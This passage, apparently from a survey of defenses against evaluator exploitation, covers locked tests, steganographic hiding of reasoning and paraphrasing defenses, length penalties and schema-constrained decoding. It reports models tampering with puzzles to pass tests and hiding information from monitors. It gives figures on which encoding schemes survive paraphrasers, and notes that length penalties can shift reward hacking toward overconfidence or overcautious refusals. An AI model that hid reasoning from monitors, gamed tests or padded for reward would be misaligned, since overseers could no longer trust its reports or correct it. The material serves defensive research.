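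Locked tests prevent the agent from editing its own score. Khalifa and colleagues recommend keeping the tests in read-only files and monitoring all other files for tampering. Monitoring is necessary because one of their models changed the puzzle instead of the test. When they also reduced the reward for tampering during training, cheating fell below 20% and the model kept improving at the real task. Strict written instructions reduced cheating too, but the model's rate of correct answers fell to zero. Locking files does not prevent overfitting to visible tests, the most common behaviour in the Qwen Team's review, because an agent can overfit without editing anything.

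Separate evaluation addresses overfitting by running the finished program on tests or data that the agent never saw. Huang and colleagues call for such checks, but found that some exploits still worked on held-out data. The tests lose their value if developers keep using them to choose between programs, because the program with the highest score is then likely to be one whose score overstates its quality.

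Simpler languages offer stronger guarantees but suit fewer tasks. A rule for reordering parts can be written in a language without loops or file access, but an operating system kernel can't. Restricting the language also constrains only the program that the agent submits. If the agent can run any command while writing that program, it can still look for the tests or tamper with the evaluator, so developers have to restrict its working environment too.

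## Hidden information in ordinary text, and paraphrasing as a defense

Steganography, as applied to text, means hiding information where an ordinary reader won't notice it. A second system that looks for the right patterns can detect the information, and so can the system that wrote the text when it later rereads its output. Free-form text has room for hidden information because there are usually many good ways to word the same meaning.

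A choice among w equally good wordings can carry log₂ w bits of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Suppose the warehouse's 100-token recommendation has 20 places where either of two wordings would do. The recommendation then has 2^20 (about a million) versions, and the choice among them can carry 20 bits. A manager who only wants to know how much to order gets the same advice from every version.

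Real answers have room for much more hidden information than this. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) measured the entropy of a small Llama 2 model's answers, which is roughly the number of bits needed to pick out one answer from those the model might give. Answers to open-ended instructions averaged 783 bits and about 1,270 characters, while answers to maths problems averaged 521 bits and about 810 characters. These figures count the choice of content as well as wording. They are upper limits for any channel that leaves the model's answers statistically unchanged, and practical schemes carry far less.

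Inspecting the text is not a reliable defense. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that some schemes produce text with exactly the same statistics as ordinary text, so no detector that looks only at the text can find the message. Detectors also need examples of innocent text for comparison, and nobody can collect such examples of a model's reasoning without first knowing which reasoning is innocent.

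### Whether systems hide information unprompted

An evaluator that scores only the visible text doesn't penalize a system for hiding information, as in Arbital's example of the cat picture, but the system has a reason to hide information only if doing so helps it earn a higher score later. Roger and Greenblatt describe how this could happen. Language models often do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps, but training may penalize some of those steps because they are too long or people dislike them. A model that hid the penalized steps in innocent-looking text would keep their benefit and avoid the penalty.

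Roger and Greenblatt trained GPT-3.5 to hide a reasoning step in ordinary text. The model had to give political answers that matched the user's views, which it could infer only by working through an indirect clue in the user's biography. When it answered directly, it matched the user 54% of the time. After training on 2,000 examples in which the wording of a neutral-looking introduction encoded that step, it matched the user 80% of the time. A control model that chose among the same introductions at random did no better than one that answered directly. Even with explicit examples, two of the six training runs failed to teach the model to use the hidden step accurately.

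This shows that a model can learn to hide reasoning when taught to, but not that models do so unprompted. The evidence in 2023 suggested that they did not. Roger and Greenblatt cite a finding by Lanham and colleagues that the exact phrasing of a model's reasoning made little difference to its answers on maths and logic problems. If the phrasing had held useful hidden steps, changing it should have made the answers worse. In *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024), Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues concluded that the models of that time lacked the abilities for advanced steganography, though GPT-4 was much better at it than earlier models. In 2026 Anwar and colleagues still called these abilities nascent.

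Training can nevertheless produce hidden signals that nobody asked for. In the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, for example, tone conveyed nationality. Anwar and colleagues note that other models could read this signal at first. It took much more training for the signal to become a private code that the original model couldn't read. They also describe an experiment by Skaf and colleagues in which a small model, penalized for using certain words in its reasoning, learned to replace them with equivalents. In both cases, the training penalized a useful piece of information but still rewarded the model for using it.

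The evidence about deployed systems is harder to interpret. OpenAI's o3 sometimes used strange words in its reasoning, and Anwar and colleagues consider it unclear whether these were harmless or an attempt at a code. Strange wording is weak evidence of hidden messages, because training can leave a model with odd but meaningless habits and a well-hidden message looks normal.

### How paraphrasing limits a hidden channel

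Paraphrasing changes the text without first trying to find out whether it contains a message. It has three steps:

1. The untrusted system writes its output.
2. A trusted model, the paraphraser, rewrites the output in different words and a different format while keeping its meaning.
3. The evaluator, the user or the next system receives only the rewrite.

The third step matters as much as the second, because hidden information can still get through if the original text reaches another system or stays where its author can reread it. For long reasoning, Roger and Greenblatt suggest paraphrasing at several points, so that the system continues each time from the paraphraser's words instead of its own.

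The paraphraser must also not preserve the hidden message on purpose. Roger and Greenblatt propose using a weaker model that can't read the message and therefore can't do this. They expect a weaker model to paraphrase well enough because rewriting an answer is often easier than producing one.

Motwani and colleagues prove a limit on what even an ideal paraphraser can remove. They treat writing as two choices, first of a meaning φ and then of a wording for it. An ideal paraphraser discards the original wording and writes a new one that depends only on φ. A hidden message M can then influence the rewritten text T only through the meaning, so

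information about M in T ≤ H(φ),

where H(φ) is the entropy of the meaning. If the system can choose among m acceptable meanings, this is at most log₂ m bits.

Suppose the warehouse system supports its recommendation with three reasons out of ten equally good ones. There are 120 ways to pick the three, so the selection can carry up to 6.9 bits. An ideal paraphraser removes the 20 bits in the wording but leaves these 6.9 bits, because removing them would change the reasons the manager receives. The bound suggests that paraphrasing works best where the task leaves little choice of content, as in a routine calculation, and worst for open-ended advice.

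Roger and Greenblatt give two reasons why real paraphrasers also leave some information that an ideal one would remove. A weak paraphraser may recognize a choice but be unable to make a good alternative one, as when a strong model picks an unusual example to explain a difficult idea. It may also fail to identify which choices matter. Two neighbouring commands in a program might be interchangeable or might work only in one order, and a paraphraser that can't determine which has to leave them unchanged. They suggest penalizing outputs that are needlessly hard to paraphrase, such as those that avoid the standard example of an idea, which would narrow the range of acceptable meanings as well as wordings.

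### The first measurements

To test paraphrasing, Roger and Greenblatt built hiding schemes by hand, because models of the time could not invent strong ones. A scheme encoded a random message in an answer, a paraphraser rewrote the answer, and a decoder tried to recover the message. GPT-3.5 did the paraphrasing in most of the tests, and GPT-4 was the strongest of the models that wrote answers. The models responded to 256 open-ended instructions and 254 maths problems.

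Some schemes hid several bits per answer without noticeably lowering its quality. After paraphrasing, almost all of them carried less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Only the schemes that lowered answer quality the most still carried more than 1 bit.

Three bits per kilobyte is about half a percent of the entropy that Roger and Greenblatt measured for open-ended answers. But the schemes used only a small part of that entropy even before paraphrasing, so the figure measures how well paraphrasing worked against these particular schemes. Roger and Greenblatt note that their estimate could be too high or too low, because programs written by people can use tools that a language model lacks while it writes, but future models might exploit regularities in language that people wouldn't think of.

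The figure is also an average, so it can be low even if a long message sometimes arrives intact. Roger and Greenblatt estimated capacity from how often the decoder recovered a complete message, and counted anything less as a total loss. For a message of n bits that arrives intact with probability f, this gives about f × n bits when n is large. By their full formula, a 30-bit message that arrives intact in one answer out of 20 counts as only 1.2 bits per answer.

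Paraphrasing lowered the performance of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers to open-ended instructions by 8%, but on maths problems the loss was very small compared with the difference between the two models. The better version of the paraphraser was given the question and kept only what was relevant to it. This version preserved almost all of GPT-4's advantage and gave better results than having GPT-3.5 write new reasoning to go with GPT-4's final answer.

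These results don't establish that the maths stayed correct. GPT-4 judged which answers it preferred, and Roger and Greenblatt deliberately ignored whether the final answer was right. In one of their examples, the original answer to a question about playing cards multiplied 1/52 by 1/4 and got 1/20. The paraphraser was supposed to keep the information in the answer, but it changed the result to 1/208, which corrected the multiplication although the method was still wrong. An evaluator who saw only the rewrite would have given the system credit for arithmetic it got wrong.

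At October 2023 prices, having GPT-3.5 paraphrase GPT-4's outputs added about 5% to the cost. Users would have waited about 50% longer, however, because GPT-3.5 was only about twice as fast as GPT-4. Paraphrasing would also reduce output quality more if the strongest model that developers could trust fell far behind the strongest model they used.

### Two paraphrasers compared

Anwar and colleagues measure hidden information by its effect on decisions. A receiver that knows the code and a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know it, perform the same task with and without the text. The usable information I is how much the text improves each one's performance, and the steganographic gap is

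gap = I(receiver) − I(sentinel).

If a text raises the receiver's accuracy by 40 points and the sentinel's by 10, the gap is 30 points. Measuring the gap doesn't require a set of texts known to contain no hidden information. It can miss information that is irrelevant to the chosen task or that the receiver saves for later. A positive gap can also mean that the sentinel is worse at the task, so Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several sentinels.

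The researchers tested two paraphrasers on summaries of loan applications. The applicant's nationality determined the correct decision, while the financial details alone predicted it only about 70% of the time. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to hide nationality in its summaries, using six schemes, and to decide on the loans from those summaries. The lighter paraphraser used a version of a prompt from earlier Anthropic research. The aggressive one was instructed to disrupt formatting, word choice and sentence structure. The table gives the decoder's accuracy on 1,000 new summaries for each scheme.

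| Where the information lay | Original | Lighter paraphraser | Aggressive paraphraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting (two schemes) | 100%, 100% | 100%, 96% | 61%, 74% |
| Word choice | 100% | 84% | 38% |
| Sentence structure | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| Content (two schemes) | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 95%, 100% |

The lighter paraphraser fully defeated only the scheme based on sentence structure, reducing accuracy to chance. The aggressive one disrupted all four schemes based on formatting or wording but hardly affected the two based on content, as expected from the bound. In *Conceptual Steganography*, Zhou and May (2026) likewise found that signals carried by the content of a model's reasoning survived rewording better than signals carried by particular words.

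The aggressive paraphraser also changed facts. A language model compared 600 rewrites by each paraphraser with the originals. It judged that the lighter paraphraser had preserved the content in 97% of cases and the aggressive one in 84%. One rewrite turned annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly expenses. Another turned 12 years into "a decade and a half", and others replaced exact amounts with vague phrases or left them out.

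To see whether such errors mattered, Anwar and colleagues had the sentinel decide on 2,000 loans from summaries with no hidden information. Aggressive paraphrasing lowered its overall accuracy only from 69% to 66%, but it made the sentinel more lenient. The share of applications it accepted rose from 71% to 74% among those that deserved acceptance and from 33% to 41% among those that deserved rejection. High expenses and negative cash flow were the main grounds for rejection, and the rewrites tended to blur these details. Paraphrasing could make evaluators of other kinds of output more lenient in the same way if it made specific faults vague.

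The six schemes were simple, and the researchers had planted them. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that codes arising during training might be noisier and easier to destroy. The experiment shows that paraphrasing can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice.

It also casts doubt on paraphrasing as a test for hidden reasoning. According to Anwar and colleagues, Anthropic was the only leading developer to have publicly reported tests for such reasoning, and its test of Claude Opus 4.6 depended on paraphrasing. Anthropic trained one copy of an earlier version of the model on Opus 4.6's reasoning and another copy on a paraphrase of it. If both copies do equally well, either the reasoning held no useful hidden code or the code survived the paraphrasing. If the second copy does worse, the paraphraser may have destroyed a hidden code or just damaged the reasoning.

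A paraphraser can also expose hidden information instead of destroying it. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite reasoning about coin flips in which code words stood for heads and tails. They rewarded it for closing the gap between receiver and sentinel, and penalized it if the receiver's answer changed. The model nearly eliminated the gap by making the hidden information usable to the sentinel. This is better for an evaluator, who can then judge the information along with the rest of the text. But the training requires a receiver that already uses the code and a task that depends on it, so developers would have to know or suspect what the system was hiding.

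### Rewriting outputs before scoring them

Paraphrasing might also protect an evaluator from outputs that exploit its biases. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines bias in an LLM judge as a systematic change in score when the surface of an answer changes but its facts and logic stay the same. A faithful paraphraser changes only the surface, so it can remove errors caused by this bias but not errors that depend on the answer's meaning.

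The benefit of paraphrasing depends on whether the paraphraser's style is consistent. In the earlier bell-curve example, the best of 1,000 outputs is about 2.3 better than average and overrated by the same amount. Suppose wording causes half of the error's variance. If a paraphraser puts every output into a uniform style, the best output is about 2.6 better than average and overrated by 1.3. If the paraphraser varies its style at random, it may replace the old wording errors with new ones of the same size, in which case paraphrasing doesn't improve best-of-1,000 selection. Reinforcement learning would still benefit, because a system can't learn to exploit errors that change at random.

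Formatting is the clearest target. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared people's preferences with those of five LLM judges on pairs of answers in which one used Markdown, a simple code for headings, bold type and lists. People preferred the Markdown version 57% of the time, while four of the judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. The study recommends either giving all answers the same formatting before judging or instructing the judge to ignore formatting. Ordinary software can remove headings and bold type without changing the words, which avoids the factual errors that the aggressive paraphraser introduced.

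Anwar and colleagues come closer to testing rewriting itself. Their sentinel did badly on one set of summaries because they were written in a different style from its training summaries, and it tended to accept every loan. When it first rewrote each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose from 47.8% to 65.2%, close to its 68.2% on normal summaries. Rewriting didn't help with summaries that contained misleading content, such as invented categories of missing information. However, the sentinel was making loan decisions and no system was training against it, so these results don't show how a judge would fare under optimization pressure.

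Trigger strings that depend on exact tokens would probably not survive a rewrite, but a near-empty answer might, because a stock opening is still a stock opening after it is paraphrased. A paraphraser that sees the question might also supply the missing solution, as GPT-3.5 did when it corrected the multiplication in the card problem. Citations and expressions of confidence are also hard to remove, because they can be part of what an answer means. If a paraphraser dropped every expression of confidence, the evaluator could no longer tell a cautious answer from a reckless one.

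Paraphrasing offers little protection against false arguments. A faithful rewrite would keep the invented evidence and consistent arguments that misled Wen and colleagues' evaluators. It might make some wrong answers more convincing by smoothing clumsy wording that would have alerted a careful reader. For code, a rewrite that preserves what a program does also preserves its exploits. A fake compiler with stored answers would pass the same visible tests after a paraphraser renamed every variable and rearranged every function.

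Developers who only want to protect the judge could score the rewrite and give users the original. Users would then get the exact figures that a paraphraser might blur, but they would also get any hidden message. If developers deliver the rewrite instead, training rewards outputs that turn out well after paraphrasing. A system might then learn to word faults in ways that the paraphraser tends to make vague. Roger and Greenblatt did not test attacks on a particular paraphraser's weaknesses. They assumed that developers would train the paraphraser after the system's training had finished, so the system could not have adapted to it. That assumption fails when the paraphraser is part of the training loop.

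## Length limits and length penalties

A faithful paraphrase of a long answer is usually long too, so paraphrasing does little about an evaluator that overrates length. Developers deal with length in three other ways:

- **A hard cap** sets a maximum number of tokens. Its purpose is to keep each output short enough for the evaluator to check in full.
- **A length penalty** subtracts points for every token from the reward during training. Its purpose is to stop a system from padding its answers because the evaluator overrates long ones.
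- **A length correction** adjusts the scores when developers compare finished systems. Its purpose is to stop a developer from climbing a ranking by making a system wordier.

Only a length cap excludes overlong outputs no matter how high they would have scored. Under a length penalty, a long answer can still win if its score is high enough, and a length correction doesn't change what any system writes.

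### Early evidence of length bias

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences and grouped the answers from before and after training by length. A rise in reward within a group would suggest that training had improved the answers in ways other than making them longer. Such improvements accounted for only 2% of the gain in reward on WebGPT (a set of general questions), 27% on a set of conversations, and 53% on technical questions from Stack Exchange. The rest came from longer answers.

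Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on length, which was highest at a chosen target. Language models standing in for human judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time on WebGPT, compared with 58% after ordinary training. The results on the other two datasets were just as close. Length alone doesn't explain this, though the judges may have favoured long answers. Picking the longest of eight answers from the original WebGPT model gave even longer answers, but they won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty steered the trained model toward more descriptive answers instead of repetitive ones.

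Removing the length bias proved difficult. With a length penalty, training failed to raise the reward on two of the three datasets. On the third, answers shrank from 94 tokens to 72 but were preferred to those from ordinary training in only 44% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues also balanced the WebGPT comparisons so that longer answers were not preferred more often. This lowered the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance, which suggests it had learned little besides length.

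Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, dealt with the same bias in a benchmark. AlpacaEval has GPT-4 Turbo compare a system's answers to 805 requests with those of a baseline system. Merely asking one GPT-4 model to be concise or detailed moved its win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%. Dubois and colleagues therefore fitted this formula to the judge's verdicts:

chance of winning = logistic(quality difference + φ·tanh(d) + request term).

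Here d is the difference in length, in standard deviations, and φ is the strength of the length effect for that system. The request term accounts for some requests being harder than others. Setting d to zero gives an estimate of the win rate at equal length. For example, if φ is 0.6 and the outputs of two equally good systems differ in length by one standard deviation, the system with longer outputs wins 61% of comparisons before the correction and 50% after it.

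With the correction, the same GPT-4 model's win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The ranking's correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 systems, though this improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Dubois and colleagues also limited the size of φ to prevent a new trick. Without that limit, a developer could cut off the answers that a system does badly on, and the formula would attribute their low scores to their length.

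The benchmark still depended on length after the correction. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a Llama 3 model's corrected win rate ranged from 23% to 29% when only the length it was told to aim for changed.

### Evaluators that prefer shorter answers

Evaluators no longer all prefer long answers. *Judging the Judges* tested five judges on 50 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but no better. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one.

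| Judge | Length bias |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

The score for Claude Sonnet 4 reflects a difference of six pairs, which may be chance. All five judges are models from 2024 or 2025. On 25 other pairs, the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, and all five judges preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time. So even the judges without a bias toward length recognized when a longer answer contained more.

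Software that scores translations can penalize length. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, took error-free professional translations and extended each passage from one segment to five. All six metrics they tested scored the longer passages lower, by 1.5 to 13.5 points out of 100 depending on the metric and language. In the training data of one metric, long translations without errors were rare, so it had learned to associate length with mistakes. Adjusting for length during its training largely removed the effect.

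The direction of the bias also depended on why a text was longer. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared short and long translations of the same passage that two professional annotators had judged equally good. The metrics trained on human ratings tended to favour the shorter version, while Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the longer one almost 60% of the time. A length penalty that improves one evaluator can therefore make another worse, and some newer reward models already rank short wrong solutions above long correct ones.

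### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Even when a penalty shortens answers as intended, it can make them worse in other ways. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each request and favours those that score above the group's average. The reward was

reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens)/100,

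where λ sets the strength of the length penalty. They trained four models at each of three values of λ, using a different random seed for each, and tested them on new questions.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
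| Average stated confidence on TriviaQA | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong (0.5 = chance) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened the answers without reducing multiple-choice accuracy, so a developer who checked only those two measures would have called it a success. But on open questions, the model became less accurate and more confident. Training without the penalty caused neither change.

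Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to the link between length and confidence. Models often write more when they are unsure, because they add qualifications, and reward models tend to favour confident answers. An invented example shows how a penalty can turn this preference into a problem. Suppose that λ is 4 and the system can give one of three answers:

| Answer | Tokens | Raw score | Penalty | Final score |
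|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough and correct | 300 | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| Correct but hedged | 100 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Overconfident and wrong | 100 | 9 | 4 | 5 |

The reward model ranks the wrong answer above the hedged one even with no length penalty, but this does no harm while the thorough answer ranks first. Once λ exceeds 3, the wrong answer ranks first. The hedged answer never does, because both short answers receive the same penalty at every value of λ.

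The experiment only partly supports this explanation. Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, the gap between average confidence and accuracy on TriviaQA widened from 24 points to 43, with 15 of those 19 points coming from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. Lamparth and colleagues did not directly test whether the reward model favoured confidence in the trained models' answers. The evidence of harm is clear only at λ = 8, and even there the 95% interval for accuracy runs from 29% to 52%. The experiment used one model, one reward model and one set of training requests.

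A length penalty can change features other than confidence. Lamparth and colleagues cite Miao and colleagues (2025), who used a similar penalty on three other models and found that the remaining reward hacking took the form of overcautious refusals. A length penalty might also encourage flattery. Across 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. However, in the GRPO experiment, there was no significant change in how often the model gave in when a user challenged its answer.

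### Why a fixed test set can miss the damage

Lamparth and colleagues classify the result of removing a bias by what happened to the true reward and whether any other irrelevant feature changed.

| True reward | Other irrelevant features unchanged | Another irrelevant feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stayed the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Fell | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

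They classify the Llama result at λ = 8 as harmful substitution. They also describe corrections that can succeed or fail depending on the data used to design them. For instance, a correction fitted to human judgments might succeed where one fitted to an LLM judge's verdicts fails.

Developers usually test a correction on an audit set, a fixed collection of outputs that doesn't come from the system they are going to optimize. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a set can always distinguish success, contaminated success, harmful substitution and overcorrection. Their proof uses an evaluator whose score is

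length + confidence + quality,

where quality is the true reward. The correction removes length and leaves confidence + quality. In the audit set, the three features follow independent bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The starting system's outputs follow similar bell curves, except that length may be correlated with the other two features.

Optimization under a KL penalty of strength 1 shifts the average of each feature by its covariance with the score. Removing length from the score therefore changes average confidence by minus its correlation with length, and changes average quality in the same way. Four starting systems give four different outcomes:

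| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit set, evaluator and correction are the same in every row, so the audit scores are too. Even the true reward of each audit output wouldn't distinguish the rows. The third row counts as substitution although confidence falls, because the definition covers a change in either direction. If the correlation between length and confidence were −0.5, confidence would rise by 0.5.

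The proof shows that an audit can fail completely, not that it usually does. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study of ten reward models in which accuracy on a fixed benchmark correlated at 0.75 with the results of best-of-n and at 0.61 with those of reinforcement learning. The proof also depends on the audit set differing from the starting system's outputs. If the audit set consists of those outputs, developers can reweight them to estimate what optimization will do. But the estimate is unreliable when optimization favours outputs that the starting system rarely writes, which are the ones most likely to exploit the evaluator.

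### Testing the optimized system

The remedy is to optimize a system against the corrected evaluator and examine what it writes. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for removing biases and found none that reported enough to establish success. Five had lowered the true reward in at least one setting, including two in the survey's own tests. Another 12 had improved an optimized system's results, but their developers hadn't checked a stated list of other features. For the remaining 13, no one had measured the true reward after optimization. The survey therefore doesn't show how many of the methods caused substitution.

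An audit of length bias can mislead when it pools answers to different requests. Lamparth and colleagues tested a correction proposed by Zeyu Huang and colleagues (2025), which fits a curve to the relationship between reward and length and subtracts it from the scores. Across five reward models, the correction lowered the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when answers to many requests were pooled. Among answers to the same request, however, it rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and most of the models now tended to score shorter answers higher.

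Best-of-n only compares answers to the same request, so only the second correlation matters for selection. The two can differ because some requests need longer answers than others. If answers to those requests also tend to score higher, a correction fitted to all requests together will penalize length too heavily within each one. When Lamparth and colleagues used the corrected scores to select the best of 64 answers, quality improved for two reward models, worsened for two and barely changed for the fifth. On maths problems, one reward model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Fein and colleagues' method, which removes a direction from the reward model's activations, did better. On general requests, it weakened the length preference within requests for all five models and improved the selected answers for four of them.

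For any new correction, Lamparth and colleagues recommend that developers:

- run best-of-n or a short period of reinforcement learning from at least two starting systems of different origin;
- measure the true reward along with length, confidence and agreement with the user, before and after the correction;
- report how much the correction changes the spread of the scores, because halving every score has the same effect as doubling the KL penalty;
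- if the true reward falls, try weaker versions of the correction.

If a weaker length correction raises the true reward, the original was too strong. If no weaker version does, the correction probably removed something useful along with the bias.

These tests can rule out substitution only among the features that developers measure. They also require a measure of the true reward, which most free-form tasks lack. Lamparth and colleagues used accuracy on TriviaQA, and would have missed the damage if they had relied on MMLU. Their theorems cover changes to the reward, but hard caps and paraphrasers need the same kind of test, since a system optimized under either may also change in unintended ways.

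### The case for and against hard caps

A hard cap does not change how the outputs within it are ranked. In the example with three answers, the thorough answer ranks first under a cap of 300 tokens. A cap of 100 tokens excludes it, and the overconfident wrong answer ranks first instead. The cap therefore has to leave enough room for a good answer while keeping outputs short enough for the evaluator to read.

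The best argument for a cap is that it leaves the evaluator time to check. Someone who reads 250 words a minute and has three minutes per answer spends 36 seconds reading a 150-word answer and has 144 seconds left to check it. With a 600-word answer, those figures are reversed. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, describes the same limit for institutions. If V is the number of items to review, L the time each one needs and C the reviewers' total time, proper review requires

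V × L ≤ C.

Naito cites evidence from patent offices that when promotions left examiners with fewer hours per application, the examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the average validity of those patents was lower.

A cap on length limits only L. If the total load grows by 30% a year, halving the time per item delays overload by 2.6 years. A submitter could also split one long document into several short ones. Naito proposes limiting the total load admitted for review and estimating each submission's share from several countable features. His argument is theoretical, and he hasn't tested whether these estimates predict reviewers' effort.

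Shorter outputs also leave fewer places to hide a fault. In SpecBench, the largest gaps between visible and held-out test scores occurred on the largest programs. A cap may also make persuasion harder. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI systems lost their lead over coached debaters when the systems had to write at roughly human length and speed. Singhal and colleagues' results give some further support for caps. The Stack Exchange answers were already close to the length limit before training, so there was little to gain from padding, and they improved the most in other ways. This may also be partly because technical questions depend less on length. A cap does not prevent a judge from wrongly accepting a near-empty answer.

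The main drawback of a cap is that it can remove what the evaluator needs. In Arbital's Sudoku example, the overseer could check a complete grid but not a fragment, so a limit that allowed only a fragment would make checking impossible. A cap can also leave no room for the sources for a claim, the steps of a calculation or the conditions under which advice holds. Lamparth and colleagues cite related evidence from Bu and colleagues (2025) that two methods for removing length bias from reward models each more than doubled the models' failure rate on requests for which people preferred the longer answer.

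A system under a tight cap may also write more densely. It can merge several steps of an argument into one sentence, or replace clearly named functions with a few tangled lines. Wen and colleagues' evaluators easily found the mistake in one program because its structure was clear, but explanatory structure is among the first things a system can cut to save tokens. Evaluators would then have less to read, but they may spend the time saved working out what the text means.

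No study seems to have measured how often people miss errors when the same content is presented at different lengths. The patent evidence concerns time, and Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion. For machine evaluators, Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Domhan and Zhu that language models mark fewer errors in longer translations. Zhang and colleagues also found that metrics give lower scores to long translations without errors, so length can lead machine evaluators both to miss real errors and to penalize correct text. To test the effect on people directly, researchers could plant the same error in short, dense and fully explained versions of an answer, give evaluators equal time for each, and count how often they find it.

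## Fixed formats and schema-constrained generation

A cap of 100 tokens still allows up to 10^500 different outputs. A schema can reduce that number to a few hundred by limiting what each part of an output may contain. Suppose a system reviews loan applications and must return three fields: a decision (accept or reject), a risk level from 0 to 10, and one of eight reason codes. It has only 2 × 11 × 8 = 176 possible outputs.

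Developers usually write such schemas for JSON, a common text format for data with named fields. They can ask a model to follow the schema or have software enforce it token by token, a method called constrained decoding.

### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding starts with one preparatory step and then repeats the other three for every token:

1. Software compiles the schema into a grammar or a finite-state machine, which lists the tokens that may come next at each point in the output.
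2. The model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
3. The software masks the forbidden tokens by setting their probabilities to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, Z, so that they add up to 1 again, and the system picks one of the permitted tokens.

At the start of the decision field, for example, the model might assign a probability of 0.5 to "accept", 0.2 to "reject" and 0.3 to all other tokens combined. Masking removes the other tokens, and dividing the two remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.7, gives 0.71 for "accept" and 0.29 for "reject".

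Constrained decoding now adds only modest computation. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, found that the program XGrammar compiled a schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds and usually slowed generation by less than 4%. Outlines, an older program, took 2 to 5 seconds on average to compile a schema and slowed four of the five models by 9% to 13%.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, work out what masking does to the probability of a complete answer Y. If the answer has T tokens and the schema permits it, then

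P_constrained(Y) = P(Y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T).

Z is never greater than 1, so no permitted answer becomes less probable. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that constrained decoding can't lower accuracy as long as the prompt, the expected format and any reasoning before the answer stay the same, and the schema permits the right answer.

Wrong answers can also become more probable. Suppose a field permits only "fraud" and "not fraud", but the model's most likely answer is "not sure". It starts with "not" 60% of the time and then continues with "sure" nine times out of ten. Masking removes "sure" only after the model has written "not", so all of the probability of "not" goes to "not fraud". The last column shows what would happen if developers let the model write freely and resampled until they got a valid answer.

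| Answer | No restriction | Constrained decoding | Redrawing until valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| not sure | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| not fraud | 6% | 60% | 13% |
| fraud | 40% | 40% | 87% |

If the right answer is "fraud", constrained decoding leaves accuracy at 40%, as the theorem guarantees. But it raises the chance of a wrong answer that fits the schema from 6% to 60%, and the output no longer shows the model's doubt. Adding "not sure" to the schema would prevent this.

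### Valid form and correct content

Constrained decoding guarantees the form of a finished output, but only for the schema features that the software supports, which vary between programs. The guarantee doesn't cover an output that reaches a token limit before its last closing bracket.

Enforcing a schema also doesn't make the content true or complete. Chavan tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. The models followed the schema on 11 to 14 tasks without enforcement and on all 14 with it. Enforcement eliminated some failures entirely. For example, two models had written the prices on a receipt as text instead of numbers, and blocking the quotation marks corrected them.

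Other failures remained. One task required a web search followed by an email, but the smallest model requested the search and never the email. The schema required only one action, so this output was valid. Chavan describes a "hollow rescue" in which another model requested both actions and got full marks, although the body of its email was just the numbers 1 to 5.

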